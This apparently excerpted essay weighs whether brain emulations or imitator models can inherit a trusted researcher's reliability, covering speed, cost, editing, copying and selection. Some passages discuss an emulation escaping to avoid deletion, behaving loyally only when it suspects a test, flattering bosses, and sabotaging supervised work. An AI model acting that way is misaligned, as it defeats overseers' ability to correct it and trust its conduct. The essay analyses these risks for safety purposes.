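By matching activity, the network also captured some information about the neurons' anatomy, even though it had never received any anatomical data. Wang and colleagues used the numbers that linked each neuron to the core to predict which of 11 anatomical types it belonged to, and they were right 32 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent by chance.

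Other parts of the model look much less like a brain. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) tested the model's artificial units as a physiologist tests neurons, by showing the model moving patterns and recording each unit's response. An early stage contained a large group of units that were strongly active whatever the pattern or its direction, and the team found no comparable group in the mouse's retina or visual cortex. A middle stage, which carries information from one moment to the next, resembled the visual cortex most closely. Just before the output, the units again fell into unnaturally separate clusters, which the model then blended into realistic activity.

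Bertram and colleagues conclude that the model is only a "partial digital twin". They studied one model with a limited set of patterns, so other models might do better. Still, training had compared only the model's final output with real neurons, and its earlier stages were brain-like only in some places.

Two models can also predict neural activity equally well while holding different information. Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, trained eight network designs on the same recordings from three freely running mice. Two of the designs had nearly identical prediction scores of about 0.53. The team then trained a simple program to identify the tilt of a striped pattern, out of eight possible angles, from each model's internal activity. It was right 78 percent of the time with one model and 61 percent with the other.

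Across all eight designs, though, those that better predicted neurons' activity tended to carry more usable information about angle and contrast. Their internal activity was also spread over more independent patterns, as it is in a mouse's visual cortex. Eight designs are weak evidence, but they suggest that improving a model's match to neurons tends to make the rest of the model more brain-like, without guaranteeing it.

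### Tuning speech models on people

In people, researchers mostly use functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow over several seconds. Each point in the image averages over a very large number of neurons. *Brain-tuning* uses these images to adjust an AI model that has already learned to process speech. *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025) describes the method. Participants listen to recorded speech in a scanner. The researchers then train a separate model for each participant, changing its internal numbers until it can reconstruct that person's brain responses from the same audio.

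*Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) tuned speech models on brain recordings from several people at once. The tuned models were better at predicting brain responses to new speech, even in people whose recordings weren't used in the tuning. They also did better than the untuned models on tasks that depend on meaning, so the brain data had improved more than their ability to predict brain responses.

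*Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) reports that models tuned on slow fMRI scans got better at predicting ECoG signals, which electrodes placed directly on the brain's surface record within milliseconds. The models had therefore apparently learned something about how brains process language, not just the quirks of fMRI.

These results give some support to the idea that brain recordings can make an AI model work a little more like a person. But gains that carry over to new people must come from what brains have in common, so an imitator tuned this way might understand speech more as humans do without becoming more like the researcher. None of these experiments tested values or decisions.

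### A scale with a gap in it

Anything engineers could build would fall somewhere between copying a brain's mechanism and copying its outputs. Even Davidad's plan used machine learning to fill in what the scan didn't show. Gwern's *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads* proposes a design that could gradually shift toward copying the mechanism. A trained network would stand in for each brain region and learn from whatever data exist about it. Together, the networks would also have to reproduce the person's choices and measurements of the whole brain, such as its electrical rhythms. As scans improved, engineers would replace the networks one by one with realistic simulations.

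To save money, Gwern would start with a model based on many people and scan only the brain regions that distinguish one person from another. Gwern suggests that personal identity survives large changes to most of the brain but is very sensitive to damage in certain regions, such as the prefrontal cortex. The injury studies support the claim that some regions are this sensitive, but they don't show that a sensitive region holds everything that makes a person distinctive.

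The share of the brain that engineers have copied realistically would be a poor measure of how much to trust the copy. Suppose they simulate 95 percent of the researcher's brain accurately and train a network to replace the part that weighs danger against pressure. That copy is an imitator when it decides whether to sign. A cruder copy that modeled this one step from measurements of her brain might predict her refusals better, even if it was worse at remembering valves. Copying more of the mechanism justifies more trust when the copied parts include the steps that lead from the situation to the decision people are relying on.

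Engineers may not know which steps those are, but they could test for gaps. They could train a copy on recordings from quiet days and see whether it predicts her brain activity on stressful ones, much as Wang's team tested its models on stripes and dots. They could also compare how she and the copy respond to the same disturbance. For example, if she agreed to take a single dose of citalopram while they recorded her brain activity, they could raise the copy's simulated serotonin by a matching amount and check whether its choices shifted as hers did. They couldn't run this test on an imitator trained only on her reports, because it doesn't simulate serotonin.

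## Emulations run faster, edited and selected

Suppose the emulation at first does exactly what the researcher would have done. Her thirty-year record is then as good a guide to the emulation's behavior as it was to hers. But an employer could run the emulation faster than any brain, make thousands of copies, alter them and keep the ones that worked best. Each of these steps makes her record a less reliable guide.

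In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes a world where all of these steps have been taken. He assumes that engineers can copy brains without understanding them, then uses ordinary economics to work out how competition would affect the copies, which he calls "ems". Employers keep copying a good worker as long as each copy earns more than its hardware costs, so wages fall. Once employers can choose among 1,000 scanned people and 1,000 useful adjustments to a mind, almost all wages are within about a factor of four of hardware costs. Most of the money goes to copies of the 1,000 most productive people, who are as exceptional as today's heads of state and Olympic gold medalists.

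Hanson forecasts what would be profitable rather than proposing a way to keep emulations trustworthy. His forecast therefore gives some idea of what might happen to the researcher's emulation if nobody made a special effort to protect what her colleagues valued in her.

### A century in a year

Running a program faster doesn't change its answers. If the emulation reads a file at 100 times human speed, and everything it sees and hears speeds up to match, it writes the same report in a hundredth of the time. For a single review, the original's record applies just as well as it would at human speed.

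Over a year, the difference is enormous:

| Speed | Experience in one calendar year | Time to live through another thirty-year career |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times human speed | 5 years | 6 years |
| 100 times | 100 years | 110 days |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 years | 11 days |

According to *Variations*, a chapter of Hanson's book, the first emulations would run at about human speed, but most would soon run between 250 and 4,000 times as fast.

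If the researcher was 60 when technicians scanned her brain, her emulation would have 160 years of memories after a year at 100 times human speed. Hanson expects minds to become inflexible as they adapt to particular circumstances, until within a few centuries of experience they can no longer compete with younger ones. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation would live through three centuries in less than four months. He also expects older emulations to lie less and be more conscientious, as older people tend to be. Both predictions extend trends far beyond the ages at which anyone has observed them.

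A fast emulation would also be lonely. If a colleague took ten minutes to answer its question, it would wait almost 17 hours by its own clock, and an hour with the director would last more than four days. It could slow down for conversations, but it would probably spend most of its time with other fast emulations, including copies of itself.

Other people helped the researcher earn her record. For thirty years they told her when she was being unfair to a supplier, or sent her home when she was tired. A perfect emulation would respond to such remarks as she did, but it would rarely hear them from anyone who thought differently, and copies of her would tend to overlook the same things.

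Her colleagues would also have trouble monitoring the emulation. If it ran at 100 times human speed, they would have to compare it with its saved first-day copy every 22 hours to check for changes once every three months of its life.

On the other hand, a fast emulation could build its own track record sooner. The laboratory could give it thirty years of practice files in under four months and see whether it stayed reliable, although people would still have to read thirty years of reports. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon pointed out that if a careful project were four years ahead of its rivals and its emulations ran 1,000 times faster than people, they would have four thousand years to work on safety before the rivals caught up. But that helps only if the emulations still want the same things at the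 end of that time, or if somebody keeps them from changing.

### Twenty thousand processors for one person

The skeptical 2026 memo estimates that an emulation could run at most about five times faster than a human on current hardware. It would need roughly 20,000 H100 AI processors and cost about $40,000 an hour.

The number of processors depends on memory. The program has to store the state of every synapse, which takes about 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes) in the memo's central case. An H100 processor holds 80 gigabytes, so the data fill 25,000 of them, which the memo rounds down to 20,000. At $2 an hour each, they cost $40,000 an hour.

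An emulation's speed depends on how quickly each processor finishes its share of the work. The program updates every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of emulated time. With 86 billion neurons on 20,000 processors, each processor handles 4.3 million neurons, and updating them takes about 11 microseconds. At five times human speed, a processor has 20 microseconds for each step, which leaves about 9 microseconds for exchanging signals. At ten times, it has only 10 microseconds, so it can't finish the updates in time.

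The arithmetic is right, but some of the inputs are doubtful. The 2-petabyte figure is based on the assumption that engineers can delete many of the weakest synapses without doing harm, which the memo acknowledges nobody has validated for detailed brain simulations. Deleting synapses also edits the researcher's brain, so the memo's central price is for an imperfect copy. Keeping every synapse would require about 3.5 petabytes and 44,000 processors, or fewer with newer chips, which have more memory.

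The limit of five depends partly on budget. With ten times as many processors, each would handle a tenth of the neurons and finish in about 1 microsecond. Communication would be the next obstacle, because at 100 times human speed each step could last only 1 microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return. If all the processors had to synchronize at every step, as the memo assumes, this kind of machine could not reach Hanson's 1,000. But signals between distant neurons take a millisecond or more to arrive in a real brain, so a program might be able to send many of them in batches. Five times human speed is a sensible guess for an early emulation on ordinary hardware, but a weak guide to what purpose-built machines could do.

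At the memo's prices, an hour of the emulation's work would cost at least $8,000, compared with about $200 for a human expert. A century of experience would take twenty years and cost about $7 billion. Laboratories are unlikely to pay that much for safety reviews, so the first emulations would probably not live long enough for very old age to be a problem.

Cheaper hardware would change this, and so might methods that need less computation. Joseph Carlsmith, who studied the question for Open Philanthropy, thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second are enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. That is about 1/600 of the memo's central figure for an emulation. But his estimate covers any program that does the tasks equally well, and a program that saved computation by doing them differently might no longer share the researcher's mechanism.

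Hanson, too, expects faster emulations to cost more. He argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that an emulation running a million times faster would cost at least a million times as much. Employers would then pay for speed only where it was useful, such as when a manager had to coordinate many tasks.

### Restarted every morning

An employer worried about drift could limit it by running each emulation only briefly. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposes saving an emulation in a well-tested state, giving each new job to a fresh copy, and deleting the copy after a short time, so that its values have little chance to change. The employer could also save the state when the worker was at her best, rested and interested, so that every copy started its job in that condition.

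In Hanson's scenario, temporary copies called "spurs" do most of the work. A spur starts at the beginning of the working day, often handles a task that takes about an hour, and ends or retires by evening. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever a spur learns from its task is lost.

This would be a serious loss for the laboratory. If the emulation discovered in March that one supplier's valves crack in the cold, the copy that started work in April wouldn't know. The copies could leave notes for their successors, but if each day's notes took two minutes to read, after 240 working days a new copy would need eight hours to read them all. The laboratory could instead let one copy work for a month, test it and save it as the new starting point. That would bring back a month of drift each time, but the laboratory would at least check for it.

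In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson also argues that if one copy spends a year on chemical hazards and another on electrical ones, there may be no way to combine what they learned into a single mind. The employer would have to keep both or choose between them. He expects a group that relied on brief copies of one central emulation to innovate much less.

Restarting the emulation also creates a danger the researcher never faced. When the director stood in her office, he had one chance to persuade her, and she would have remembered it the next time. If he controlled the emulation, he could try an argument, restart the copy and try another. If each argument had an independent 1 percent chance of working, he would have about a 95 percent chance of getting a signature within 300 attempts (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>). The emulation could be exactly as firm as she was and still give in,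 because her record shows how she responded to pressure a few times, not hundreds of times with her memory erased in between. The laboratory would have to prevent any one person from restarting it in secret.

The emulation would also have to accept its own deletion. Shulman notes that emulations concerned with their own survival would rather escape. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers thought or leaned toward thinking that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought she dies. Hanson expects emulations to regard the end of a short-lived copy as a part of their lives they won't remember. The researcher may never have considered how she would feel about being deleted. If she would have hated the idea, a perfect copy of her that was told it would be deleted at the end of the day would have a motive to escape,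 which never influenced her own work.

### A hundred small improvements

Hanson imagines about 1,000 useful "tweaks" to minds. Because brains remain poorly understood in his scenario, engineers can't reorganize them much beyond that. Shulman describes how engineers might find such changes by altering the software to mimic the effects of drugs, surgery or different genes, trying each alteration on copies, and deleting the failures. He expects most alterations to cause impairment or mental illness, and a few to make the worker more productive.

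Suppose that each edit the engineers keep has a 1 percent chance of changing the emulation's values in a way that nobody notices. If the edits are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 does so is

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 63 percent

To bring this below 5 percent, each edit's chance would have to be about one in 2,000. Showing by testing that a type of edit is that safe would take around 6,000 trials without a failure, and the trials would have to be able to detect a change in values.

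The 1 percent figure is invented, and the edits might not be independent. If one tool made them all, they might all do the same damage or all be harmless, depending on whether the tool had a fault. An unnoticed change could also be small, or even an improvement. But someone chooses each edit for its effect on the work, whereas ordinary copying errors are accidental. An employer who measured only speed would count an edit as a success even if it also made the emulation slightly less careful about strangers.

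An edit can also remove something useful without changing the emulation's values. Engineers might well remove the researcher's tiredness, since it limits how long the emulation can work. But the emulation's judgment might still decline after twelve hours, and her colleagues would get no warning because it would no longer slow down or ask for another day.

Drugs can shift a person's moral choices within hours, so at least some edits that raise productivity would probably change them too. Salamon warns that brains can become inhuman quickly once people start editing them. Shulman adds that intense competition could force everyone to adopt a risky edit that made workers more productive, because anyone who refused would go out of business.

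Unlike a doctor, the laboratory could keep the unedited emulation, compare it with the edited one after each edit, and undo any change that mattered. The researcher's record still applies to the unedited version, so that version could serve as the standard. This works as long as the laboratory has the resources to run both and its edits aren't so extensive that the two would be expected to disagree.

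### An emulation that nobody can redesign

Byrnes contrasts two kinds of emulation in his essay on uploading. The first, which he wished for, is a program nobody understands that perfectly simulates a good person. Changing parts of it at random would mostly just break it. The second comes from *reverse engineering*, which means working out what each part of the brain does and how, then building a program that does the same. Its makers could run it unchanged, give it ten times as many neurons in the cortex, or replace its ordinary human drives with a single drive to raise a company's share price.

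He would prefer the opaque program for safety, because its owners could do little except run the person they had copied. The researcher's record would still apply because the owners couldn't improve her. But he expects the makers of any working emulation to need a good understanding of the brain, and he thinks this knowledge would be hard to keep secret for long.

Opacity might also protect less than he hopes. One commenter on his essay doubted that random changes would break most emulations. Many of the edits Shulman describes require very little understanding. An engineer doesn't need to know how judgment works to turn up every serotonin receptor by a tenth and see whether the emulation works longer hours. Changes like these may be the most dangerous, because the emulation keeps working and its owners can't tell what else they have altered.

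Understanding how the emulation works would help with that problem, because engineers who knew which circuits produced the researcher's concern for strangers could check them after every edit. But they could also use that knowledge to remove the concern deliberately. Whether a well-understood emulation is safer than an opaque one therefore depends mostly on who owns it.

Even if nobody edits the researcher's emulation, the work of building it could lead to systems that aren't copies of anyone. According to the essay that calls emulation research harmful, researchers will learn to reproduce many parts of the brain long before they can reproduce a whole person. A program that captured how neurons learn, for example, might be valuable to AI companies, which could build it into a system with whatever goals they liked. Such a system might owe some of its abilities to human brains, but no particular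 person's conduct would be evidence about its values.

The essay concedes that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far. The memo agrees, and estimates that another $100 million for emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. But this estimate is based on a period when nobody was close to emulating a brain, and the essay is concerned with what researchers would discover when they were nearly there.

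### The best of a thousand

An employer can change what kind of worker it has by choosing among candidates, without editing any of them. Cold Takes describes digital people who copy themselves hundreds of times to try different ways of learning a skill, then make many copies of the most successful version. Shulman suggests doing the same with thousands or millions of copies and using the best performers as the template for the next generation.

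Suppose an employer picks the most productive of 1,000 candidates, and productivity has a slight negative correlation of −0.2 with trustworthiness. Perhaps the fastest workers cut a few more corners. Put both traits on a scale where the average candidate scores 0 and one standard deviation is 1. If both follow a bell curve and the relationship between them is a straight line, then a candidate with productivity *p* has an expected trustworthiness of −0.2 × *p*. The top score among 1,000 random draws from a bell curve averages 3.24, so the winner's expected trustworthiness is

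−0.2 × 3.24 ≈ −0.65

The winner is therefore about 0.65 standard deviations less trustworthy than the average candidate, and would be below average about three times in four. The gap grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 0.31 standard deviations for the best of 10 to 0.97 for the best of a million.

This calculation assumes that a correlation found among ordinary candidates also holds for the most extreme one, which may be false. It also assumes that the employer measures productivity perfectly and considers nothing else. Nobody knows the real correlation, which could just as well be positive.

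The result also depends on whether the candidates are different people or copies of the researcher. If they are 1,000 different people, the laboratory can read the winner's own record before relying on her. Copies of the researcher would all share one record, and the laboratory couldn't use it to tell which of them had changed. But copies differ much less than people do, and the laboratory would have no basis for choosing among them until they had received different edits or had different experiences.

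If the copies vary a tenth as much as people do, one round of selection would lower expected trustworthiness by only 0.065 of the standard deviation among people. But the employer could copy the winner, let the new copies diverge, and choose again. If each round produced the same amount of new variation, ten rounds would bring the total drop to 0.65. After each round, the original's record would be weaker evidence about the latest winner, even though each winner had behaved almost exactly like the one before.

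### Choosing for trustworthiness

If the correlation were +0.2 instead, picking the most productive candidate would raise expected trustworthiness by 0.65. Hanson expects something like this because he thinks the most productive emulations would tend to be conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable.

Employers could also select for trustworthiness. If its correlation with productivity is −0.2 and an employer gives the two traits equal weight, the best of 1,000 candidates will on average be about 2 standard deviations above the mean in both. That is less productive than the top candidate on productivity alone, who would average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, but still excellent. Even a poor test of trustworthiness would help. If its scores had a correlation of only 0.5 with actual trustworthiness, and its errors were unrelated to productivity, the chosen candidate would still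 average about 0.7 standard deviations above the mean in trustworthiness.

Salamon points out in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that existing knowledge of human psychology could help in choosing whom to emulate, so selection could begin well before anyone is scanned. Shulman likewise recommends shaping the first emulations through careful selection, testing and cultivation. He suggests checking copies with psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of their software.

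It is less clear what employers would select for. On Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan asks why they wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. Hanson predicts that emulations would flatter their bosses more and criticize them less, as people do now when they want to get and keep power. A director might sincerely call such a worker trustworthy, but a test of loyalty to him might reject the researcher because she had refused to sign when he wanted her to.

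Staged situations have a similar weakness. Hanson expects emulations to agree to occasional tests in simulated worlds that they can't tell from real ones. An emulation in a strange situation would suspect a test and behave especially loyally, which could make it more reliable while the suspicion lasted. But a copy that refuses to sign because it thinks the laboratory is watching isn't refusing for the researcher's reason, and it might sign if it thought the test was for obedience.

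Shulman also worries about what groups of like-minded copies could do. Copies that shared aims and were willing to be deleted for them could outcompete workers who cared about their own survival. They could staff an army or a police force whose members never changed their minds. Such groups might enforce a treaty against dangerous weapons or a permanent dictatorship, depending on whom their makers copied and why. Hanson replies that shared values are hard to maintain, and that contracts and property rights can provide most of the same cooperation. He sees no reason to expect groups on anything like that scale. If Shulman is right, though, choosing the wrong person to copy would have much larger consequences than a bad appointment does today.

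In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) considers what to do if the first productive emulations are unstable or not very human. A company that waited for better ones might lose to a competitor that didn't. He proposes using the untrustworthy emulations to make trustworthy ones, under human supervision to prevent escape or sabotage.

This plan relies on supervision for safety, so nobody has to trust the early emulations because of whom they were copied from. Supervision slows the work, however. For example, if emulations did 95 percent of the research at 100 times human speed and people did the other 5 percent at their own pace, the whole project would go only about 17 times faster than with people alone. That would still be very useful. The hard part would be checking the result, since a saboteur could introduce a fault that the supervisors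 couldn't recognize.

### The same steps with an imitator

Engineers can do all of this to an imitator too, and they routinely do much of it to language models. A language model already writes faster than a person, and its developers can run thousands of copies. Its weights normally stay fixed during use, so it can start every task from the same saved state, as Shulman's short-lived copies do. The director could restart it and try another argument just as easily. Developers also retrain their models and keep the versions that score best, and the calculations for 100 edits and 1,000 candidates apply to these versions unchanged.

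A laboratory that trusts a researcher has more reason to trust an unedited emulation of her than to trust an imitator, because the emulation shares her mechanism. Every edit and round of selection weakens that reason. After enough of them, the laboratory would have to judge the emulation mainly by its own conduct, as it would an imitator.

In that case the imitator's lower running cost becomes an advantage. According to the memo, a current language model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, and the processors needed for one emulation could run well over a thousand copies of such a model. A million dollars would buy 25 to 125 hours of the emulation's work, perhaps enough for a few dozen long reviews, or more than ten million short reports from an imitator. The laboratory could test the imitator on every file it had received, with a thousand variations of each, and repeat the tests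 after every round of retraining.

The researcher would not have answered most of those variations, so people would have to judge for themselves which reports were good. But they could find out whether retraining had changed the imitator's behavior, including in rare cases such as refusals. An emulation would cost $40,000 an hour to run, so the laboratory could afford to check for such changes in only a few cases, and it would have good reason to leave the emulation as it was on the first morning.
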